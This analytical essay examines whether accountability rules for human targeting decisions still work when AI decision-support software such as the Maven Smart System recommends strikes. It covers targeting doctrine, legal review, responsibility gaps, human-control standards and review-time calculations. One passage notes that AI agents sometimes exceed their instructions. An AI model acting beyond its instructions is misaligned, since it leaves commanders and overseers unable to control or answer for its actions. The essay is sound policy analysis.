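# When accountability rules for human operators carry over to AI-assisted military decisions

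## How armed forces hold people to account for the use of force

Armed forces use rules, reviews and penalties to hold their members accountable for decisions to attack. A person is accountable for a decision when they have to explain it to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Lawyers review new weapons, staff officers check proposed targets, commanders issue orders on when troops may fire, and investigators look into strikes that go wrong.

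States developed these accountability arrangements for decisions that people made from photographs, maps and radio reports. Some armed forces now use artificial intelligence to find targets and suggest how to strike them. Many governments hold that the old arrangements still apply because a person still decides. The same law still binds an officer who approves a strike on a computer's recommendation, but the checks that used to catch officers' mistakes may no longer catch them.

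A planned air strike shows how the checks fit together. Suppose analysts believe that a warehouse on the edge of a city stores missile parts, and the air force bombs it some weeks later. The United States has published its procedure for such a strike. The general doctrine is in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), which commanders must follow unless they judge that exceptional circumstances dictate otherwise. The Joint Chiefs' *Target Development Standards* (2016), which the Pentagon has since replaced, gave more detailed rules for preparing targets. Other countries divide the work differently, but the outline is much the same. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (2025), by Blanchard and Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, condenses several published doctrines into four phases: setting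 goals, identifying targets, carrying out the mission and assessing the result.

### The law an attack has to satisfy

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, limits every attack. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at military targets, never at civilian property or at civilians taking no direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precaution requires attackers to take feasible steps to check the target and spare civilians, including calling off the attack if the target turns out to be unlawful.

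A warehouse is normally civilian property. It becomes a lawful target if its use contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and its destruction would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. If the enemy stored missile parts there in February but moved them out in March, an April strike based on February's intelligence may hit an ordinary civilian building. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that out-of-date maps are part of the preliminary explanation for the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026.

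### From weapon to approved target

Legal review of the weapon takes place long before anyone considers striking the warehouse. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but requires reviews under its own policy. Government lawyers conduct the review and write an opinion. That opinion covers the bomb and its normal uses, so it can't establish whether dropping the bomb on this warehouse is lawful. Experts have not settled how far the duty to review applies to software that only recommends targets.

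Target development begins once a commander has set objectives and priorities. An analyst nominates the warehouse and opens an electronic target folder, which holds the imagery, the location, the building's supposed function, the sources for each, and the relevant legal information. Reviewers in the command then check the folder independently. They send it back with detailed reasons if it falls short; otherwise, the warehouse becomes a candidate target.

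Target vetting checks whether the intelligence about a target is accurate. Under the 2016 standards, the command asks at least four agencies to vote: the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery. Each may concur, concur with comments, disagree or abstain. An agency that disagrees has to give its reasons, and one with no relevant intelligence has to abstain and explain why. If an agency doesn't respond, the command may not count that as an abstention. It has to ask again and, if the agency still doesn't vote, tell the commander or the officer who will decide on the target. The votes go into a database alongside the target.

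The Joint Chiefs of Staff set a routine period of ten working days for answers on candidate targets and considered about 20 targets manageable in a session. A command could ask for answers within 48 hours, but it had to explain why, and citing "operational necessity" alone was not enough.

Vetting is optional. The 2016 standards warned commanders that skipping it could significantly increase their risk. Two years later, the Joint Chiefs of Staff advised against vetting every target because that would overload the agencies and take attention from the difficult cases. They reserved it for targets that the commander thinks analysts may have misidentified or civilians may also use. Even after a vote against a target, the commander can still order the strike. Vetting contributes to accountability mainly by creating a record that an investigator can later use to see who objected, on what grounds,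 and who overrode them.

Target validation is the check on whether striking the warehouse would serve the commander's aims and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. A military lawyer gives a recommendation, and the commander or a senior officer appointed by the commander, often the head of operations, makes the decision. The result goes into the same database. The warehouse then goes on either the general target list or a restricted list, where the entry records who imposed the restriction, why, and who may lift it. Hospitals, schools and other protected places belong on a separate no-strike list.

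Validation is also temporary. The warehouse needs to be validated again before it moves from a list for planning to a list for attack. Each command sets a limit on how old the supporting intelligence may be. Once the intelligence on a target passes that limit, the target comes off the list and should be vetted and validated again before it returns.

Meanwhile, specialists choose a weapon and estimate the harm to nearby civilians. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), which has since been replaced, gave detailed rules for that estimate. The Joint Chiefs ruled out deciding on strikes that could harm civilians by a mechanical or numerical process alone, so the estimate informs the commander's judgement but doesn't replace it. If the expected harm exceeds a set threshold, the decision moves up to the secretary of defense or the president.

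Authorisation is the last step before the mission. Rules of engagement are orders stating when, where and against whom military personnel may use force, and who may authorise it. They can be stricter than the law; a government might forbid all strikes within a city for political reasons. The joint force commander, who leads the whole operation, approves a ranked list of targets or delegates that approval. Staff officers then turn the list into tasking orders for particular units. The approved list and the orders show who authorised the attack on the warehouse and under what limits.

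### The strike and its aftermath

On the day, the crew and their controllers must confirm that they are looking at the right building and that nothing has changed. They may use their own eyes, radar or other sensors. If it becomes apparent that the warehouse is no longer a lawful target, they must cancel or suspend the attack. The mission report is the basic record, and aircraft video and radio logs often supplement it.

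The process described so far is deliberate targeting, in which a force plans its strikes in advance. In dynamic targeting, the target appears or changes during operations. Suppose the crew spots a missile launcher on a road near the warehouse. Someone still has to validate it against the law and the rules of engagement, but in hours or minutes instead of weeks. An aircraft with both sensors and weapons can go through most of the steps by itself, with much less coordination. The process therefore leaves fewer written records, and a lot depends on the guidance that commanders issued beforehand.

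After the strike, analysts judge whether the bomb hit, what it destroyed, whether the weapon worked as expected and whether the strike harmed civilians or their property. They may recommend a second attack. Their reports are used mainly to plan the next round of targeting. A report of unexpected damage can prompt an inquiry, but the analysts' job is not to assign blame.

Armed forces use investigations to determine whether anyone was at fault. The law of war requires states to investigate and repress violations. Many inquiries begin as administrative investigations, which are internal and establish facts and may recommend discipline or reform, but are not trials. In the US Army, for example, a commander appoints an officer who collects documents, questions witnesses and submits findings, which the commander can accept or reject. After reviews of mistaken strikes in Syria, the Pentagon issued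 a 52-page set of rules on preventing civilian harm and dealing with its aftermath, according to Military Times' *Pentagon revamps how it prevents, handles collateral damage in strikes*.

An investigator who wants to know why the air force bombed the warehouse needs the target folder, the agencies' votes, the lawyer's advice, the orders and the video. If the staff wrote nothing down, the investigator has to rely on what they remember. The investigation file is then the basis for any discipline, which ranges from counselling or a written reprimand, through removal from command, to a court-martial, the military's criminal trial.

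### Crime, misconduct and state responsibility

Suppose the warehouse held furniture and the bomb killed twelve people. Several kinds of responsibility might follow, and people often run them together.

Individual criminal liability can lead to prison, and it usually depends on what the person knew and intended. A pilot who bombed a building in the honest belief that it held missile parts has probably not committed the war crime of attacking civilians, though courts and scholars disagree about how far recklessness can count as intent. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can also be criminally liable if they fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes.

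Administrative discipline requires much less than criminal punishment and is based on the service's own rules. An analyst who copied an old photograph into the folder without checking its date may have committed no crime but may still deserve a reprimand or lose the job.

Under the law of state responsibility, a state answers for what its armed forces do. If a strike broke the law of war, the state owes reparation even when no court convicts anyone. The state harmed by the strike might bring the claim, and no one has to identify the individual at fault.

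If everyone took feasible precautions and the mistake was reasonable, the deaths may involve no crime, no misconduct and no breach by the state. The law of war allows for some honest errors, so it is important to know what counts as a reasonable check, particularly when software did part of the checking.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An AI decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions for a person to approve, such as a program that marks a warehouse on an analyst's screen as a possible target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. One example is a drone that searches an area for enemy radars and dives on whichever it finds.

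According to Blanchard and Bruun, autonomous weapons operate only while a force is carrying out the mission. People make general choices in advance, such as the type of target, the area and the duration, and the weapon applies them to particular objects. Forces can use decision-support systems, by contrast, in almost every phase of targeting, to nominate targets, propose munitions, track a target's movements or estimate damage afterwards.

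An autonomous weapon that mistakes a bus for a military truck will attack the bus unless something intervenes, but if decision-support software makes the same mistake, somebody has to believe it and act on it before anyone gets hurt. That person's involvement is the main reason to think that ordinary accountability still applies when the software is used.

The boundary between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons is less firm than these definitions imply. The American Patriot air-defence system can fall into either category, depending on its setting. The operator decides whether to engage a detected target in manual mode, while the system engages by itself in "auto-fire" mode. Blanchard and Bruun also warn that an operator who passively approves every recommendation has in effect turned a decision-support system into an autonomous weapon.

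### What the Maven Smart System does

The best-documented example of decision support is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the US military. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by using image recognition to sort through drone footage. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, described the current system in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, drawing partly on unpublished Palantir documents.

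Maven combines data from satellites, drones, radar, intercepted signals and other sources on one map. In 2024, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources. Image-recognition models search the pictures and draw a yellow box around each possible target, and a person can confirm or correct the label. When the user selects a target, the software proposes and ranks aircraft or other forces that could strike it, comparing their distance, fuel and time to strike. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result from the same screen.

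Language models, the technology behind chatbots, let users ask questions in ordinary English and request possible courses of action. Anthropic's model Claude did this at first, though the Pentagon moved to drop it in 2026 after a contract dispute. Klare reported that commanders can also have the system list targets by type, rank them by importance, and use damage reports to produce new lists within minutes of a strike.

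The US military already used computers in targeting in 2018, when the Joint Chiefs of Staff encouraged commanders to automate steps where possible but warned them not to rely on automation for expertise. No single tool covered the whole process at the time. In March 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven had replaced eight or nine separate systems. That month the Pentagon also ordered that Maven become a permanent budgeted programme. CSIS estimated that Maven had roughly 80,000 users, extrapolating from an earlier count and Palantir's own growth figures.

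The gains in speed look large. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets. That figure does not show how quickly those targets were reviewed, since some may have been on target lists for years. CSIS concludes that Maven speeds up decisions without any loss of rigour, but it bases this on evidence about output and staffing and gives no error rates.

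### Machine speed, opacity and delegation

Software of this kind could strain the older checks in several ways.

Software works at machine speed when it recommends or acts faster than people can check each item as the procedure requires. If vetting allows ten working days for 20 candidate targets, and a program starts producing 20 an hour, the same analysts can no longer vet them all. They can fall behind, skip some, or look at each for only a few seconds. Whether a program runs at machine speed also depends on the staff available to check its output, so a large headquarters may keep up with a program that would overwhelm a small one.

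A system is opaque when its user can't find out why it gave a particular output. Suppose the software labels the warehouse "missile storage" with a score of 87 percent. The analyst can see the photograph and the score, but can't tell whether the label came from the shape of the crates, the trucks outside or an old entry in a database. If it came from the old entry and that entry is wrong, checking the label against the database won't expose the mistake.

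Delegation means letting a system make a choice that a person with authority used to make. It can be explicit, as when someone switches on Patriot's auto-fire mode, but it can also happen without anyone quite deciding on it. Suppose a senior officer used to choose which of 200 candidate targets the staff should examine each morning, and now a program ranks them and the staff start at the top. The officer still approves every strike, but the ranking determines which 30 targets the staff examine that day.

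## The claim that existing rules already cover AI-assisted decisions

Governments have mostly made this claim in diplomatic talks about autonomous weapons, though some word it broadly enough to cover decision support too. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a United States paper for those talks, states that the law of war "provides a robust and appropriate framework for the regulation of all weapons". The United States (2019) later called the same law "a comprehensive framework to govern the use of autonomy in weapon systems" and added that internal procedures for testing and legal review were essential to implementing that law.

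In the American view, the same law applies however sophisticated the machine is. The United States repeated in 2024 that what matters is "how human beings are using the weapon and what they expect it to do". Its *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) listed three uses of autonomous functions: striking a chosen target more accurately, informing a commander's choice of targets, and attacking targets that the commander did not know of when activating the weapon. Maven falls under the second use. American officials therefore apply the same body of law to a program that highlights a warehouse on a screen and to a drone that picks its own target.

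Britain takes a similar view of the law but has gone further on human involvement. In a 2022 policy paper, its Ministry of Defence ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without human involvement suited to the context. At talks in 2025, Britain supported the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, published by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will.

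The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and a few other arms. In 2019 its member states agreed on eleven guiding principles for autonomous weapons, affirming that the law of war applies fully to such weapons, that people cannot transfer accountability to machines, and that forces should operate the weapons within a responsible chain of human command. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, noted the agreement that human responsibility "must be retained". States then argued about the type and degree of human involvement they needed, which the principles had left open (CNAS, 2021).

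The non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States drafted in 2023, covers military AI more widely. By September 2024, 54 states had endorsed it. They agree that military AI must comply with international law and that its use must be accountable "within a responsible human chain of command and control". They also agree that personnel should exercise "appropriate care", that defence staff should be able to audit the systems, and that users should have enough training to understand a system's limits and resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The commitments on auditing and training suggest that even the United States, the claim's main sponsor, expects existing law to need supplementing.

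### The case for relying on existing law

The law of war places duties on states and on the people who plan, approve and carry out attacks. The article *Autonomous Weapons* describes these as obligations that humans cannot delegate to machines. An officer's duty to verify that the warehouse is a military target is therefore the same whether the tip came from an informant, a satellite photograph or a program.

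The legal scholar Leah West makes the fullest case that existing rules are enough. In *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, West (2024) reads the duty of precaution as already regulating the choice of tool, which amounts to a performance standard for AI without a new treaty. Under this reading, attackers must use software where feasible if it would improve target identification or estimates of civilian harm. They may not rely on it if it performs worse than the available analysts, and a commander who does so breaks the law even if no civilian dies.

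The standard is demanding, though. West says a commander needs to know how many people or objects of doubtful status are in the area, how well the system tells civilians from fighters, how often someone updates its data, and how it weighs old information against new. A commander who cannot get this information still has the duty but no good way to meet it.

Another argument is that armed forces kept using the same investigations and courts-martial as radar, guided missiles and remotely piloted aircraft put more machinery between the attacker and the target. In July 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser with one of the most advanced computerised air-defence systems of its time, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Navy investigators found from the ship's recorded data that the airliner had been climbing while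 crew members reported that it was descending. The United States later compensated the families, though the Navy disciplined nobody. The ordinary procedure established what had happened because the system had kept measurements that investigators could compare with the crew's statements.

Mines support this claim less well. A mine can explode long after the person who laid it has left. The general rule against attacking civilians already bound that person, but states decided they also needed a new procedure. They added a protocol on mines to the 1980 convention, with a requirement to record the location of planned minefields. Without a map, it would be hard to clear a minefield or work out who had laid it.

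Supporters of existing law also worry that, under a separate regime for AI, an officer might blame the software. Air Canada tried a similar defense before a Canadian tribunal, arguing that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements to a customer. The tribunal rejected the argument in 2024 (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, *Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). The worry is a good reason not to give machines legal responsibility of their own, but it is a much weaker objection to new rules that add duties for people, as the mine protocol did.

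### The treaty talks of November 2026

At the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, member states put off deciding whether existing law was enough for autonomous weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a binding protocol, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding text or were open to one. Russia argued that humanitarian law already governs the technology, and the United States preferred voluntary norms, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

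Magnus Løvold, who followed the drafting closely and writes for the pro-treaty group Lex International, reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that a draft at 2 a.m. on the last day still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Earlier in the week, delegates had argued over a sentence under which the new text would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add rules only "where necessary".

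An expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide later whether to make it binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). But the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), which promotes the law of war, regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

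The deadlock is weak evidence about whether the law suffices, because under a consensus rule a few determined governments can block agreement whatever the merits. The two camps also agree on more than the deadlock implies. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025) describes existing rules as technology neutral and notes that the convention's members reaffirmed in 2019 that these rules apply to autonomous weapons. The ICRC still wants a treaty. Hardly anyone in Geneva disputes that the law applies, but the camps disagree about whether such general rules are specific enough for soldiers to follow and for others to enforce.

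The Geneva talks also leave out software that only recommends targets. The advocacy group Human Rights Watch addressed that software in a briefing for separate UN discussions in June 2026, calling for a moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states have put safeguards in place. Its *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) accepts that existing law binds the people who use these systems. But it argues that the law assumes a decision-maker with enough training, information, time and procedural support to exercise judgement, and that AI can take those away.

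### Seven premises

The claim that accountability rules carry over to AI-assisted decisions therefore needs more than a point about who has legal duties. Written out in full, it has seven premises:

1. Duties bind people, whatever tool they use.
2. The reviewer has time to check the recommendation.
3. The person deciding can know what the recommendation rests on.
4. A person with authority makes the choice, within set limits.
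5. The tool in use is the one that lawyers and testers reviewed.
6. Investigators can reconstruct the decision afterwards.
7. Consequences reach someone able to prevent a repeat.

The premise about duties is a statement of law, so if it is true in one headquarters, it is true in all of them. The other premises are mostly matters of fact, and their truth may vary between headquarters or change over time, for example after a software update.

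An officer might have four seconds for each target and see only a score, using an untested version of the program in a unit that keeps no logs. The officer would still have a duty to verify the target, and a court could say so. The premise about duties alone therefore shows that the rules apply in law. But nothing in this headquarters would keep a furniture warehouse off the strike list, and nobody could find out afterward how it got there. The procedures work in practice only if the other premises also hold.

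Each of those premises supports particular steps in the targeting process. Vetting takes time, and a lawyer who validates a target needs to know why it was proposed. Rules of engagement assume that somebody with authority is choosing. Legal review is of little use if the supplier replaces the product afterwards. Investigators need records, and discipline prevents a second mistake only if it affects somebody who can change whatever went wrong. One premise can therefore fail without the whole system failing. For example, a unit with badly overworked reviewers can still bomb the wrong building even if its logs are good enough to explain the mistake afterwards.

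The legal duty is to do what is "feasible", so what the law requires depends partly on practical conditions. West recounts that when states drafted the rule, Britain and others took "feasible" to mean whatever was practically possible in all the circumstances, including those relevant to military success. The official commentary calls this reading too broad because it could put the mission ahead of the protection of civilians. On the British reading, a reviewer with 300 targets to check in a morning is arguably required to do less checking on each one. Human Rights Watch replies that a force should not be able to create its own time pressure and then use it as an excuse.

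If Human Rights Watch is right, a force that gives its reviewers more recommendations than they can properly assess is breaking the law. Under the more permissive reading, the force may be complying with a duty that now requires almost nothing, so the fact that the law still applies would offer little reassurance.

### The responsibility gap

Philosophers have raised the best-known challenge to the premise that duties bind people whatever tool they use. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn from experience create a "responsibility gap". People normally hold a machine's operator responsible because the operator can predict and control what it does. If a machine changes its behaviour as it learns, neither the operator nor the manufacturer can fully predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that nobody then has enough control to bear responsibility for the result.

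Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in 2007. He began from the moral principle that fighting a war is permissible only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He then considered who could be held responsible when an autonomous weapon kills civilians. Blaming the programmers seems unfair if they warned buyers that the weapon could choose wrongly. Blaming the commander also seems unfair, because the commander could neither predict nor control the weapon's choice. Punishing the weapon would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow found no one who could justly be held responsible and concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

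One reply, made in *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), is that a series of human decisions leads up to the use of any such system, so a chain of responsibility always exists. As it stands, this doesn't answer Matthias, who knew that people build and switch on machines. He argued that none of them may have known enough to deserve the blame, and that could be true even in a long chain where everyone knew a little.

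Civilian law offers a better answer. Blycha and colleagues note that, in the law of negligence, a person has to foresee the kind of harm but not exactly how it will happen. Users now know that AI agents sometimes exceed their instructions, so this unpredictability is part of the risk they accept. On this reasoning, an officer who knows that a program mislabels one building in fifty can't claim to be surprised when it mislabels a furniture warehouse. The officer is responsible for managing the unpredictability that Matthias treated as removing responsibility.

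This argument has limits. It comes from the law on compensating victims, and criminal law usually requires more than carelessness, though lawyers, including Kevin Jon Heller and Marta Bo, disagree about how much more. It also assumes that somebody measured the error rate and told the officer. Blycha and colleagues themselves believe that AI agents create a "legal attribution gap", partly because courts work slowly and may be unable to trace which person should answer for an agent's act.

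West replies that the law has never treated every civilian death in war as a possible crime by someone in the chain of command, and that the gap argument wrongly assumes it does. West asks instead whether AI reduces the existing ability to hold people liable. In West's view, commanders took appropriate care if they reasonably understood the system, used it lawfully and for its intended purpose, and met their obligations when something went wrong. If they didn't and a war crime results, existing law applies to them.

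West allows for cases in which no one is at fault. A component may break unforeseeably, as it can in any weapon. Software may also fail unforeseeably, and West accepts that this risk is greater with AI. No individual would be criminally liable in either case, though the state could still have to answer for the violation.

This is persuasive as an account of legal doctrine. West also concludes that existing law can hold people accountable for AI-related violations at least as well as for other violations. That conclusion is partly a prediction about how often failures will occur without anyone being to blame. West calls cases with no punishable wrongdoer rare but gives no figures. If unforeseeable software errors cause a larger share of wrongful deaths in the future, more investigations will end without finding anyone at fault, even though the rules haven't changed.

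So the premise about duties still holds. Matthias and Sparrow give reasons to think that a duty can bind everyone involved without anyone having broken it, but that does not mean the duty ceases to exist. They were also writing about machines that act without a person's approval. With decision support, the responsibility gap arises only to the extent that the officer's approval is a formality. This does not affect Sparrow's moral principle, since a state might comply with every legal rule and still be unable to name anyone who deserves the blame for a death.

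### Control, judgement and command

Even if the duties stay with people, governments still have to say how much those people must do. Many governments and campaigners answer with "meaningful human control", a phrase from the 2014 Geneva talks that has no agreed definition. Hepworth and colleagues identify four elements that definitions tend to share: operators have suitable training and information; they can intervene and have time to do so; the system is well tested and predictable; and an accountability framework covers the system from design to retirement. These elements overlap heavily with the premises about time, information, testing and consequences.

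The American alternative is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase comes from a 2012 Pentagon directive that was updated in 2023, and American doctrine and directives changed further in 2026. American officials argue that the quality of the decision is what counts, because an operator may have complete control of a weapon and still use it badly. They also say that no fixed amount of human involvement suits every weapon and battlefield. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) describes the key issue as ensuring that machines carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. *Human Responsibility Retained*, from the Lieber Institute, a research centre at West Point, reports that American officials restated this position before the 2026 conference and again declined to accept fixed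 thresholds.

The two standards can give different results. Suppose an officer sends a drone to hunt for enemy radars over open sea for two hours, out of radio contact. The officer chose the area, the time and the type of target with care, and knows from testing how the drone behaves. This could well satisfy the American standard, but it would fail any version of meaningful human control that requires someone to be able to call the drone back.

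Some American military lawyers think the distance between the standards is smaller than the diplomacy suggests. Major Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, argues in *The End of the Loop* (2026) that the Pentagon already applies meaningful human control in effect, though in a disjointed way, and should adopt it openly for developing, selecting and attacking targets. He also wants the Pentagon to drop the popular assurance that there is a "human in the loop", because the phrase sets no minimum for what the human does and anyone can redraw the loop. He gives the example of a driver using adaptive cruise control, who is in the loop if it includes steering but is merely supervising if it covers only speed and distance.

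Whether Maven has a human in the loop also depends on which step the loop covers. A person approves the strike, but there may be nobody involved in the ranking that moved this warehouse to the top of 200 candidates. A government that promises only to keep a human in the loop has therefore told the public very little about who chooses the targets.

Hepworth and colleagues want to replace control with command. Their model is mission command, a philosophy with Prussian roots that many Western armies profess. A commander states the purpose, limits and required result, and leaves subordinates to work out the method. They argue that constant control needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam, and that supervising every action loses the speed that made the machine attractive. Commanders don't control their human subordinates this way either. Their proposal, "meaningful human command", would let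 a machine act on its own within the commander's intent.

It is a sensible description of how armies already delegate. But when subordinates are human, mission command holds both them and their commander accountable. A lieutenant who goes beyond the orders has to explain why, can lose the job or go to prison, and knows this beforehand. None of that applies to a machine, so the commander has to carry the lieutenant's share of the accountability as well. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that the fit is imperfect. In comparing mission-command principles with what machines can do, they rate mutual trust "no" and rate shared understanding, commander's intent, orders and initiative "yes and no".

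The command model could still work where the limits are tight and the testing is good, because it shifts human effort to the planning stage. With decision support, a commander might allow a program to nominate military vehicles but never buildings, and only in areas that civilians have left. A person with authority would then have made the important choice. The commander would rely less on anyone having time to check each recommendation, so the limits would have to be right.

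### The same wrong target from an analyst and a model

Suppose an officer is deciding whether to strike the furniture warehouse. In one version, an analyst recommended the strike, relying on an old database entry that listed missile parts there. In the other, a model produced the recommendation based on the same entry. In both versions, the officer approves the strike and twelve people die.

| Premise | The analyst recommended it | The model recommended it |
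|---|---|---|
| Duties bind people | Holds | Holds; the officer had the same duty to verify |
| Time to check | Holds if the analysts send a manageable number of targets | Holds at the same rate; fails if hundreds arrive and the staff stays the same size |
| The basis is knowable | Usually holds; the officer can ask, and the analyst can point to the entry | Holds only if the software displays the entry as well as a score |
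| A person with authority chooses, within limits | Holds | Doubtful if the model's ranking settled what the staff looked at |
| The tool is the reviewed one | Barely arises; training and supervision do the job of a review | Fails if the supplier has changed the model since its review |
| Investigators can reconstruct the decision | Mostly holds, through the target folder and an interview | Depends on whether the unit kept the inputs, the output and the model version |
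| Consequences reach someone who can prevent a repeat | Holds if a superior retrains the analyst and has the entry corrected | Fails if the inquiry ends with a reprimand for the officer and nobody corrects the data or the model |

The analyst does not do better on every row. A complete log would be better evidence than the analyst's memory, because people are often wrong about why they reached a conclusion, and an analyst who has just learned of twelve deaths has a motive to remember more checking than took place. The model's column also contains many conditions, but an armed force could meet all of them. The officer is in much the same position as with the analyst if the recommendations arrive slowly enough, the staff choose for themselves which ones to examine, the software shows its sources, lawyers have reviewed the version in use, the unit keeps its logs, and someone has the authority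 to correct the data.

The mistake could still spread further with the model than with the analyst. The analyst's habit of trusting old entries affects only the targets that analyst handled, and a colleague might have noticed the date. The model may have treated old entries the same way for every building in the city, in which case the mistake is already in several hundred other target folders. An inquiry limited to the warehouse would leave those buildings on the list.

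## Target review when recommendations outpace the people checking them

The claim that accountability rules carry over assumes that a reviewer has time to check each recommendation. In their 2016 doctrine, well before the current AI tools arrived, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that the intelligence agencies had limited capacity to vet targets. The usual allowance of ten working days for about 20 targets was meant to protect that capacity.

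### What the check involves

An agency vetting the warehouse assesses nine elements, including the building's identity and location, its function, its importance to the enemy's wider supply system, the effect analysts expect from destroying it, and the sources behind the file. The agency judges the file using its own kind of intelligence and leaves the merits of an attack to the lawyer and the senior officer who validate the target.

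The ten working days were waiting time, and the work may have taken an analyst an hour. A long wait still has some value because it leaves time to request a new photograph or ask a colleague who knows the site. Planning the flights adds more time. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) put the American cycle for assigning aircraft and crews at 72 hours and think AI could shorten it. They quote Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, who says AI tools can turn work that took hours or days "into seconds".

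When time was short, the 2016 standards let a command skip vetting, proceed without an agency's vote, or adapt how it validated and listed targets. The only step it could not drop was having an authorised person validate each target and approve the final list. A force could therefore cut most of its checks on accuracy and still truthfully tell the public that a human had approved every strike.

### An illustrative calculation

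Suppose a force has 1,000 proposed targets to review in 24 hours and 20 reviewers, each working 12 hours. The reviewers have 14,400 minutes between them, or 14.4 minutes per target. If two people must check every target independently, each has 7.2 minutes per target.

Suppose that 1 percent of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong and that reviewers catch half of those. The force then bombs five of the ten wrong targets. In general, the number of wrong strikes is N × e × (1 − c), where N is the number of proposed targets, e is the share that are wrong, and c is the share of wrong targets that reviewers catch. If e and c stay the same, ten times as many proposed targets will produce ten times as many wrong strikes.

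| Proposed targets in 24 hours | Minutes of review for each | Wrong targets at 1 percent | Wrong strikes if review catches half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 144 | 1 | 0.5 on average |
| 1,000 | 14.4 | 10 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 100 | 50 |

The bottom row is probably too optimistic because it assumes a reviewer with 86 seconds catches the same share of mistakes as one with more than two hours. If the catch rate fell to a fifth, the force would make 80 wrong strikes, sixteen times as many as at 1,000 targets.

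The 1 percent figure is invented, because measured error rates are hard to find. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in early testing Maven identified tanks correctly 60 percent of the time, against 84 percent for human analysts, and that its accuracy dropped to 30 percent in snowfall. Those rates are for labelling pictures with an early version of the software. Several other checks follow before a strike, so the rates are weak evidence about e.

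Striking faster does not by itself add errors. If a war involves 10,000 targets, a force that hits them all in ten days will make as many mistakes as one that takes a hundred days, provided it checks each target equally well. The tenfold increase therefore applies only if the software leads a force to strike more targets in total. But a fast campaign leaves less time to learn from mistakes. If a force that strikes ten targets a day bombs a furniture warehouse and discovers that its database is out of date, it can correct the database before doing much more harm. At 1,000 a day, it may hit hundreds of other targets from the same database before anyone has studied the damage.

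Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said in an interview quoted by CSIS that before such tools, analysts spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. At that rate, an eight-hour day included 14.4 minutes of analysis, so if a program now does all the gathering, an analyst can do a day's worth of analysis in that time. This favours the software, but Cukor was speaking loosely, and gathering data was also a form of checking, because an analyst who had to fetch the warehouse's file from another terminal had a chance to see the date on it.

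### How fast targeting has become

Most of the public figures on speed come from people who build, buy or command these systems. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) is the source of the claim that about 20 people now do the work of 2,000. The study is based on interviews with members of the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, Pentagon officials and contractors. The corps developed its version of Maven through exercises that end with live fire at practice targets. These exercises are a good test of how quickly a staff can get from a satellite image to an artillery order, but they don't adequately test whether anyone would catch a mistaken target, such as a furniture warehouse.

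According to Probasco, Army leaders hope that Maven will let units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. In a cell of 20 people where one person handles each decision, that rate allows 72 seconds per decision.

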